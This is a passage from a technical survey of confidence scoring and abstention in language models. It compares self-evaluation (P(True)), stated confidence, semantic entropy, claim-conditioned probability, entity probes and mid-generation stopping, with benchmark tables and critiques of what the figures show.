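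The same researchers found that showing the model many of its own samples before asking whether one of them is correct could significantly improve its judgment. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* uses this form, listing the samples as "brainstormed ideas" above the proposed answer. Drawing the samples takes extra compute, which removes much of P(True)'s efficiency advantage.

Asking the model to check its answer fails when the model has learned something false. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then judge that answer correct because of the same false belief. Repeated sampling doesn't help much either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA's misconception questions and found averages of 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Semantic entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.58, where chance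 is 0.5.

Anthropic's researchers found it harder for models to judge their own samples because models tend to rate these as more plausible. This is a selection effect: a sampled answer is likely to be one that the model already rates as probable, so the wrong answers it has to check are the ones it rates as most plausible. The effect needn't involve any preference for their own work, since the models in that study had no way to tell their own text from anyone else's.

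### Four samples and a multiple-choice question

The best-known test of self-evaluation for abstention is *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, by Jie Ren and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It dates from 2023 and used PaLM-2 Large and GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), so it is now mainly of historical interest. For each question, the researchers sampled four answers at temperature 1 and removed duplicates. Each scoring method then selected one of the remaining answers and assigned it a confidence score.

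The first method turns the samples into a multiple-choice question. The model sees them labeled A to D, and the probability of each letter serves as its score. Ren and colleagues identified three problems with this:

- The score can depend on the order of the answers. Averaging over every possible order changed the results little, so they kept the original order.
- Several samples may be correct, and they then divide the probability among themselves. Two correct answers might get 0.45 each, while a lone correct answer to another question gets 0.90.
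- All the samples may be wrong, but the model still has to pick a letter.

To address the third problem, they added "none of the above" as an extra option. The system still returns one of the sampled answers, but its confidence is the negative of the probability of "none of the above". In one experiment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* instead replaced one of the ordinary options with this phrase, which made both accuracy and calibration worse.

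The second method checks each answer separately with a yes/no question, which is P(True) with different wording. The third is a hybrid that uses the multiple-choice question to choose an answer and the yes/no question to score it. Its fullest form also subtracts the probability of "none of the above" from the probability of "yes".

The researchers measured ranking with what they call calibration-AUC, which is the ordinary AUROC of the chosen answers and doesn't measure calibration despite its name. The table uses their 0-to-100 scale, where 50 is no better than guessing. TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarize.

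| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 39.8 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 50.1 | 42.1 | 53.2 |
| Multiple choice | 53.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Multiple choice with "none of the above" | 72.6 | – | 49.5 |
| Yes/no check | 73.8 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Yes/no check with the other samples shown | 68.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Hybrid | 73.8 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
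| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 75.3 | – | 52.1 |

On TruthfulQA with PaLM-2, the yes/no check scores almost 24 points higher than normalized likelihood. The paper's text describes normalized likelihood as still below 0.5, but this is correct only for GPT-3, since the paper's table gives 50.09 for PaLM-2.

Most rows describe different sets of answers because each method selects its own. Sequence likelihood selected a correct answer for 48% of the questions and the yes/no check for 59%, so part of the difference between them comes from the choice of answer. The plain multiple-choice score and the plain hybrid, however, both return the answer with the most probable letter, so their answers are identical. Replacing the letter's score with the yes/no check on these answers raised the AUROC from 53.2 to 73.8. This is the study's clearest evidence that judging an answer by itself gives a better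 abstention score than comparing it with the other options.

The full hybrid had the highest AUROC, but its extra multiple-choice query brought no measurable benefit for abstention in this experiment. The area under the curve of accuracy against abstention rate was 58.1 for the full hybrid and 58.2 for the simple yes/no check, which also chose slightly more accurate answers.

The other two columns of the table give little support for self-evaluation. With GPT-3, no score exceeded 51.7. Its interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers couldn't compute the versions with "none of the above". On TL;DR, every score was between 46.7 and 55.2. The TL;DR labels came from a reward model that predicts human ratings with 71% accuracy. Errors in the labels pull any score toward 50, so the true differences may be larger. A summary also has no single fact to check, and the prompt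 asked whether it was "concise and comprehensive".

The large gain therefore comes from one model on one dataset of 817 questions. Likelihood is also an unusually poor signal on TruthfulQA, because the dataset is designed around popular misconceptions, which a model is likely to write. Self-evaluation was tested on the same misconceptions, yet it worked for PaLM-2. The model may have learned both the popular saying and that it is a myth, and a direct question about truth may have brought out the second. The yes/no prompt may have helped, since its question was whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". If this explanation is right, self-evaluation should do much worse on misconceptions that are not corrected in the model's training data.

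Ren and colleagues also let PaLM-2 criticize and revise its answers before scoring them. With the yes/no check, revision raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 59% to 66% but lowered the AUROC from 73.8 to 70.6, meaning the scores were slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

### Self-checks on small open models

A year later, P(True) also did clearly worse than semantic entropy in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Phalod's study from May 2026 compares P(True) with likelihood on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Phalod scored the text of each option by its mean or summed log-probability, took the option with the highest mean as the answer, and then asked the same model whether this answer was correct. The table gives the AUROCs for the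 default wording of that question.

| Model | ARC: mean | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: mean | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
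| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

In Phalod's experiment, P(True) ranked answers best for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it ranked them worse than summed likelihood did for every model, the opposite of the result with PaLM-2. Likelihood may have done better relative to P(True) in this experiment because the models scored fixed options instead of writing their own answers.

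AUROC overstates how much P(True) helps with abstention on ARC-Challenge. For Phi-2, P(True) had a higher AUROC than the sum but a worse area under the risk-coverage curve (0.28 against 0.23, where lower is better). AUROC measures only how well each score ranks its own answers, whereas the risk-coverage curve also depends on how many of those answers are right. The sum chose its own answers, and these were probably more accurate than the ones P(True) had to judge. With Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) had a lower error rate than the sum when half the questions were accepted (12% against 15%), but a higher one at 80% coverage (27% against 24%). Phalod didn't test using the sum to choose the answer and P(True) to check it, which is an obvious next step.

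The failures are also hard to interpret. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, when guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that knows so few of the answers has little knowledge to check them with. The DeepSeek model was also trained to reason at length before answering, which this experiment did not let it do.

The wording of the check mattered for some models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, a prompt that described the task as an audit gave an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the default prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC differed by less than 0.01 between the two prompts on both benchmarks. In some settings, P(True) improved the ranking but made calibration worse, so a developer who needs accurate probabilities would have to recalibrate the scores.

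Larger models don't necessarily do better. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked three models about data in tables and then asked each one in a separate turn whether its answer was correct. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.61. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while its confidence stated as a number scored 0.812. The paper concludes that the second pass destroys the signal, but the 0.812 shows that the model can still produce useful information about its errors when prompted differently.

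A check that returns only "yes" or "no" also limits the system's control over how many answers it withholds. Suppose the check returns "no" for 10% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Its AUROC is then 0.525, and the system can withhold either only the answers that received a "no" or all answers. The probability the model assigns to "yes" may still help rank the answers that received a "yes".

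### Training the check

If a prompt doesn't bring out a useful judgment, a developer with labeled data can train one. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, did this with GPT-2 and OPT models, which were already old and small at the time. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before or after the text like extra words. Their method, ASPIRE, has three steps:

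1. Train one soft prompt to answer the questions in the target dataset.
2. Generate ten likely answers to each training question, and label them correct or wrong by their word overlap with the reference answer.
3. Train a second soft prompt, placed after the answer, so that the model predicts the word "correct" or "wrong".

The second soft prompt doesn't affect the answers, because the model has already written them when it comes into play. The system can also reuse the computation from the answering step, so the check adds little cost. The final score combines the learned judgment with the mean log-probability of the answer:

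score = 0.75 · mean log-probability + 0.25 · log P("correct").

The table shows AUROCs for OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, after the first training step.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean likelihood | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| P(True) without training | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Learned check alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Learned check and mean likelihood | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

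Without training, P(True) was close to guessing, and an OPT model with 30 billion parameters did no better. Training raised P(True)'s score by 0.20 to 0.30. The trained check alone was still worse than plain likelihood on TriviaQA, but combining the two worked best on all three datasets, so they contain partly different information about errors.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the labels. Chen and colleagues used word overlap both to train the check and to test it, so the check could learn which phrasings are scored as correct as well as which answers are true. Untrained P(True) did not have this advantage. The method also needs a lot of data, and the results in the table used 50,000 training examples per dataset. With 5,000, the combined score only roughly matched semantic entropy on a model adapted with the full set. More recent methods, including ConfTuner and LACIE, train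 models to state better-calibrated confidence in words.

### Confidence stated in words

Research on stated confidence slightly predates P(True). According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers taught models in 2022 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and found in 2023 that asking an instruction-tuned model for its confidence can work better than using token probabilities.

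The most common problem is that the model's stated confidence scores cluster at the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If 90% of answers share the highest score, the system can't choose a coverage between 0% and 90%, because any threshold accepts either the whole cluster or nothing.

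*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The test used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and 14,267 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works. The two scores correlated at about 0.54, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable.

Neither signal was well calibrated. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Both signals scored around 0.34, where lower is better. The model got about 38% of the questions right, so stating a confidence of 0.38 every time would have scored better, at 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.24. The signals could still be useful for ranking answers, which the Brier score doesn't measure separately.

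Zong and colleagues tested abstention directly with Llama-3-8B, the only model in their main experiments that provided token probabilities. They compared stated confidence with mean token probability, setting each threshold so that the system answered 44.7% of the questions. The error rate on the answered questions was 57% with stated confidence and 61% with mean token probability. Stated confidence did better, but the system was of little use with either score, because it declined most questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong.

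I-CALM is a prompt that lets the model decide whether to answer. It contains a request for the model's confidence, a payoff for each outcome, and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main experiments, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a model that maximized its points would answer only when p exceeds 0.7.

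The table compares this prompt with a threshold on stated confidence at equal coverage.

| Model | Coverage | Error rate, threshold | Error rate, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The appendix lists the access name for the model labeled GPT-5 mini as "gpt-5.5", so it is unclear which model produced the first row. I-CALM did worse than the threshold on that model, about the same on Gemini, and better on Llama. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, which is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. This is the average of a 78% gain on Llama, a 16% gain on Gemini, and an 8% loss on the first model.

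The measure also depends on what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. To find this out, Zong and colleagues ask the model for a best guess after every "I don't know". If these forced guesses are less accurate than the model's normal answers would have been, its abstentions look better targeted than they were. The error rates in the table don't have this problem because they include only answers the system returned.

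Other experiments show that the model doesn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should restrict answers to cases where p exceeds 0.994, but the error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%. Since a correct answer earned only 1 point, a model that maximized its score would have declined every question, but the model still returned about two thirds of its correct answers. The payoffs work as a rough instruction to be more or less careful, so a developer has to measure their effect rather than calculate it.

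The effect of prompt wording on stated confidence is disputed. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it, and criticizes most benchmarks for using a single prompt template. Zong and colleagues found almost no change in calibration across paraphrased prompts or across scales such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Their paraphrases did not change the task's structure, so both findings could be correct.

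*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with two internal measures in Qwen2.5-14B. Stated confidence correlated positively with token-probability confidence in 15 of 16 settings. Its correlation with low entropy over the answer options was weaker and often negative. This second result is hard to interpret because the comparison used the average of the confidences that the model stated for each option in turn. If exactly one of four options is correct and the confidences are consistent, they add up to 1, so their average is 0.25 however certain the model is.

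*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, July 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had the best Brier score, 0.103. The paper's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Several models did worse than this despite reasonable accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so it would also score 0.367 if it answered about 63% of questions correctly.

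Even the best of these Brier scores doesn't establish that stated confidence can separate wrong answers from correct ones, which abstention requires. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% has a Brier score of 0.09, better than any of the 15, but its confidence is the same for wrong and correct answers. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence tracks correctness, so a developer who plans to have the model abstain when its stated confidence falls below a threshold also needs the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve for that confidence.

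## Scoring single claims in long answers

Stated confidence, likelihood and semantic entropy usually apply to a whole answer, so they don't identify which claims to withhold from a long answer such as a biography or a medical explanation.

### Ten claims in one paragraph

Suppose a paragraph contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system that withheld every paragraph with an error, and no others, would withhold about 40% of such paragraphs.

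Most of the withheld text would be true. Paragraphs average 0.5 false claims (10 × 0.05), all of them in the withheld 40%, so a withheld paragraph averages 0.5/0.40 = 1.25 false claims and 8.75 true ones. For 95% of paragraphs to have no false claims, each claim would need a 99.5% chance of being right.

Real errors are not fully independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. If each paragraph has ten claims and 95% of all claims are correct, the share of error-free paragraphs can range from 50%, if no paragraph has more than one error, to 95%, if every paragraph with an error is entirely wrong. Withholding whole paragraphs therefore discards fewer correct claims when errors cluster.

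Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error. Fadeeva and colleagues had four 2023 models write biographies of 100 famous people, with a limit of 256 tokens per biography. GPT-3.5's biographies contained about 39 claims each, and an automatic fact-checker found support in Wikipedia for 89% of these claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 1% of the biographies would contain none.

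A system can score each claim by asking the model about the same fact again, by reusing the token probabilities from when the model wrote the claim, or by using a trained probe.

### Turning claims back into questions

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies. Simply resampling each sentence doesn't work, because one sample may describe the person's family and the next their profession. The samples then differ in meaning even if the model knows all of these facts. The researchers avoided this by fixing the question before sampling:

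1. GPT-4 splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, GPT-4 writes six questions that the claim would answer, without using the claim's specific facts.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the biography up to that point.
4. The system groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
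5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With four items per question, the entropy has only five possible values. It is 0 nats if all four agree, 0.56 if one differs, 0.69 if they form two pairs, 1.04 if only two agree, and 1.39 if all differ. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the system sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

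Farquhar and colleagues identify the question-writing step as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss obvious aspects of the claim. Suppose a biography states that a woman opened a bakery in 1950, and the model invented the year. Questions about what she opened will all produce the same answer. If only one of the six questions asks about the year, and all four items for it differ, the average entropy is 1.39/6 = 0.23 nats. A claim for which one item differs from the other three on every question scores 0.56, so the claim with the invented year looks safer.

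The biography in the prompt can also hide an error. If an earlier sentence gives the wrong birth year, the model may use that year every time it works out the person's age at a later event, and the answers will agree even though they are wrong.

The test set was 21 biographies written by GPT-4, each about a person who has a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims. The researchers checked every claim by hand and found 45 false ones. They compared semantic entropy with two baselines. For the "self-check" baseline, they asked GPT-4 whether the statement was likely to be true. For the other, a version of P(True), they showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers, asked ten times whether the original was true, and used the share of "yes" replies as the score.

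Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either baseline. It also left the most accurate set of claims until the system had rejected 20% of them, at which point P(True) became slightly more accurate. But 45 of the 150 claims were false, so even a perfect ranking would leave 15 false claims among the 120 that remained after 20% were rejected. Semantic entropy therefore had the highest accuracy only at settings where at least one in eight of the remaining claims was false.

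The sample is also small. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, or more if errors cluster within biographies. The experiment shows that the method can work on paragraphs but doesn't measure its advantage precisely.

The method takes a lot of computation because each claim requires 18 new answers. A biography with 39 claims requires about 700, plus the questions and the comparisons of meaning.

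### Removing doubt about wording and topic

Fadeeva and colleagues avoid resampling by reusing the token probabilities. They point out that a model's uncertainty at a given word can be about which kind of claim to make next, how to phrase it, or which fact to state. Only uncertainty about the fact indicates a likely error. Semantic entropy removes the effect of phrasing, but uncertainty about the kind of claim can remain.

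Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is the probability of a word's meaning given the text so far and the kind of claim the model is making. If each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim, the definition of conditional probability gives

CCP = P(meaning | text so far) / P(kind of claim | text so far).

To compute this, the system takes the ten most likely words at that position and substitutes each for the word the model wrote. A small entailment model then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the two words count as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative counts as a different fact of the same kind. If it does neither, the alternative belongs to another kind of claim and the system ignores it. The formula becomes

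CCP = Σ p(entailing words) / Σ p(entailing or contradicting words),

where the written word counts as entailing itself.

Suppose a model writes "In 1950 he became a doctor", and its probabilities for the last word are as follows.

| Word | Probability | Compared with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.40 | same meaning |
| father | 0.30 | another kind of claim |
| physician | 0.20 | same meaning |
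| lawyer | 0.10 | contradiction |

The CCP of "doctor" is (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.86. The word's own probability is only 0.40 and the token entropy is 1.28 nats, because both also reflect the choice between "doctor" and "physician" and the possibility of mentioning a child instead.

The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of the claim-conditioned probabilities (CCPs) of its words. If "1950" has a CCP of 0.90, another word has a CCP of 0.86, and the rest have a CCP of 1, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.23.

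The result depends on the entailment model's judgments. Someone can become both a doctor and a lawyer, so a strict entailment model would find no contradiction between the two sentences. The calculation would then exclude "lawyer", and the CCP of "doctor" would rise to 1.

The table gives AUROCs for English biographies. The first four columns use labels from FActScore, an automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia. The last column uses human labels for 100 of Vicuna's claims.

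| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

CCP scored best in every column, usually by 0.04 to 0.09. But an AUROC of 0.66 is weak, and on GPT-3.5, the strongest of the four models, CCP was not much better than guessing. One possible reason is that OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token. In a separate test on Vicuna, using five alternatives instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02.

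Noisy labels probably lowered all the scores in the first four columns. FActScore's labels matched the human labels on 77% of the 100 claims, but labeling every claim true would have matched them on 70%. Noisy labels explain only part of the difference between the two Vicuna columns. CCP scored 0.74 on the same 100 claims with FActScore's labels, so these claims were also easier to rank than the full set.

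CCP ranked the 100 claims better than FActScore, which had an AUROC of 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a fact-checker that uses external sources. CCP's lead of 0.06 is weak evidence for this because the sample contained only about 30 false claims.

Some individual scores show how the method succeeds and fails. It gave an uncertainty of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1.0, to the false claim that the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 (she died on 2 October). But it gave only 0.14 to the false claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, and 1.0 to the correct claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute.

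The CCP calculation added about 9% to the time needed to generate and score 100 biographies. This figure excludes the time spent splitting the text into claims and matching each claim to its words in the original. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 for these steps, which in practice could take longer than the scoring. Matching also failed for around 5% of Vicuna's claims.

Fadeeva and colleagues use the score to highlight doubtful text instead of deleting it. One word can belong to several claims, so their system leaves a word unmarked if it belongs to any claim that passes the threshold. If only the year in "born in Leeds in 1950" were doubtful, the system would highlight "1950" but not "born", which also belongs to the claim about Leeds.

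### Probes for invented entities

CCP and the question-based method need a finished text to split into claims. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues instead score each token while the model is still generating text.

To train them, Obeso and colleagues collected prompts that ask for detailed factual text, including biographies, legal cases and medical topics, and generated long answers with several models. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labeled each entity in the answers as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as invented. The full training set, which also included short trivia answers, contained about 25,000 outputs.

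For the hidden state h of a token at a late layer, the linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. A stronger version of the probe adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the model's own weights. The linear probe doesn't affect what the model writes, but the adapters can, so training them requires a penalty for changing the model's output.

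The baselines included token entropy, also taken as the maximum over the entity's tokens, and a form of semantic entropy computed by cutting the text just before the entity and sampling ten continuations. The table gives AUROCs for two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains general factual prompts, and HealthBench contains medical prompts that the researchers left out of training.

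| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
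| MATH | 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long factual text, sampling ten continuations worked no better than using token entropy, probably because the entropy of the samples includes uncertainty about what to mention. After "She studied", for example, one continuation may name a subject and another a city. Farquhar and colleagues designed their questions to avoid this problem, so the experiment does not test question-based semantic entropy, which might have done better.

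The probes' lead on long text is large, but the labels probably exaggerate it. The same procedure produced the training labels and the test labels for LongFact and HealthBench. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe can learn the procedure's biases, such as labeling hard-to-verify details as invented, while token entropy isn't trained on the labels.

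MATH is a check on this because its labels come from comparing final answers and the probes were not trained on mathematics. The linear probe tied with semantic entropy on the 8B model and beat it by 0.07 on the 70B model, so some of the advantage is real, at least for the larger model.

The TriviaQA scores are higher than one should expect from a deployed system. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removed the questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which are likely the hardest to classify.

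For abstention, the important measure is the share of invented entities a system catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. On LongFact with the 70B model, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones, the linear probe 65%, semantic entropy 39% and token entropy 30%. Semantic entropy and token entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71, so AUROC alone would not have shown the difference between them at this threshold.

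Even the best of these probes would raise many false alarms. If one entity in ten is invented and the probe flags 72% of the invented entities and 10% of the others, only 44% of the flagged entities are invented.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they had. Training on long text and testing on trivia lowered the score by less than 0.05. The probes also worked on text by other models once the probe's own model had processed it, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A developer who uses a closed commercial model could therefore run an open model over its output and probe the open model, which requires an additional pass.

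### Names, dates and numbers

Token probabilities should work best on names, dates and numbers. When a model writes a birth year, most of the likely alternatives are other years, which contradict one another, so uncertainty about the token is mostly uncertainty about the fact. At a verb or an adjective, many alternatives only rephrase the same claim or lead to a different one.

The measurements fit this explanation. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63 for whole claims in the English biographies with automatic labels, 0.65 to 0.74 for entities in long text, and 0.84 to 0.94 for entities that answer trivia questions. These figures come from different models and labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

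In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) scored all of the text instead of only its entities. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on RAGTruth, whose labels mark passages that the supplied source document doesn't support. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.60 on RAGTruth and 0.54 on open questions that ten other small models answered without a source document.

Skipping function words is not enough to isolate uncertainty about a claim, because the content words still mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about phrasing and topic. When Fadeeva and colleagues counted function words as fully certain, the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on Vicuna rose from 0.63 to 0.66, but the AUROC of the plain product of token probabilities fell from 0.60 to 0.59.

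Token signals also provide little information when the error is in a relation between entities. Obeso and colleagues' labeling procedure marked the phrase "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The senator and the Senate are both real, but the stated link between them could be false. No single token expresses that link, so the model's uncertainty about it may not be visible at any position.

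The evidence therefore supports using token signals on entities as a group. The averages combine names, dates, numbers and citations, so they don't show which type is easiest to score. For years and other numbers, the system should use the maximum uncertainty across the entity's tokens, because the uncertainty may be limited to the last digits.

### Stopping in mid-answer

Bar-Shalom and colleagues give a formal definition of a system that stops during generation, as the one by Obeso and colleagues does. Their selective generator is a pair (f, g), where f is the language model and g is a function that decides whether to continue. Given the text so far, x₁ to xₜ, g returns 1 to deliver the next token or 0 to withhold it and stop. With a confidence score κ and a threshold τ, g returns 1 when κ is at least τ. Generation stops at the step

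ρ = min{t ≥ 0 : g(x₁, …, xₜ) = 0} + 1,

and the reader receives the first ρ − 1 tokens. If g never returns 0, the reader receives the full answer.

Because answers can now be partly delivered, one coverage figure is no longer enough:

- Coverage is the share of answers delivered in full.
- Token-coverage is the average fraction of each answer delivered.
- Selective risk is the share of the delivered text that is wrong, with every answer weighted equally whatever its length.

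Suppose a system delivers a ten-token answer with one wrong token. It stops a second answer, which would have had 20 tokens, after eight correct ones. Coverage is 50%. Token-coverage is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%. The selective risk is the sum of the wrong fractions divided by the sum of the delivered fractions, or (0.1 + 0)/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 7%.

In the formal definition, g depends only on the text before the token. If a model is equally likely to follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" or "Sydney", a fixed g must therefore deliver both cities or withhold both, because the preceding text is identical. To use the token's own probability or activations, a system has to generate the token and hold it back while checking it. In experiments on unsupported text, Bar-Shalom and colleagues used one score for each window of eight tokens, so a live system that did the same would lag slightly behind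 the model.

Their own monitor, LEMON, is a neural network that takes as input the token probabilities and the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers trained it on five of the six models and tested it on the sixth, so it needed no labels from the model it monitored. Its better version averaged an AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.60 for token probability alone. On Llama-2-13B, the largest of the six models, it increased generation time by 6%.

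When the researchers used these scores to stop generation, the area under the risk-coverage curve averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability (lower is better). LEMON did better in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task and tied in the other. The labels for some of the models came from another language model, and they mark text that the source doesn't support, even though that text may be true.

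Stopping an answer early can remove much of its text even when overall token-coverage is high. In one of the most favorable cases, Llama-2-13B answering questions from retrieved passages, a threshold with 90% token-coverage reduced the rate of unsupported text by more than 43%. The system delivered 73% of the answers in full. The missing 10% of tokens must all have come from the other 27% of answers, which therefore lost on average 0.10/0.27, or 37%, of their length.

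We can compare stopping with the alternatives using the paragraph of ten claims, where each claim again has a 95% chance of being right. The table gives the average number of true claims that reach the reader, first with a perfect detector and then with an imperfect one. The imperfect detector catches 70% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones, which is roughly how the best probe performs on entities.

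| Response to a flagged claim | True claims shown, perfect detector | True claims shown, imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the whole paragraph | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Stop before the claim | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Delete only that claim | 9.5 | 8.6 |

With the imperfect detector, 1.7% of the claims shown are false under each of the three policies, because every claim shown has passed the same check, and errors and flags are independent in this example. Stopping is therefore no safer per claim than deletion, and it removes more than 40% of the true claims that deletion would keep.

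The comparison leaves out some advantages of stopping, which avoids the computation needed for the rest of the answer and prevents the model from building on a false statement. Deletion also requires more work. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that simply removing uncertain claims can leave incoherent sentences, which someone has to repair or have a model rewrite.

False alarms also accumulate with length when a system checks every token. If each correct token has a 0.1% chance of triggering a stop, independently of the others, only 61% of correct 500-token answers reach the end. Developers therefore have to set the threshold using answers of realistic length, because a threshold that rarely stops short answers may stop a large share of long ones.

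## Effects of post-training and step-by-step reasoning

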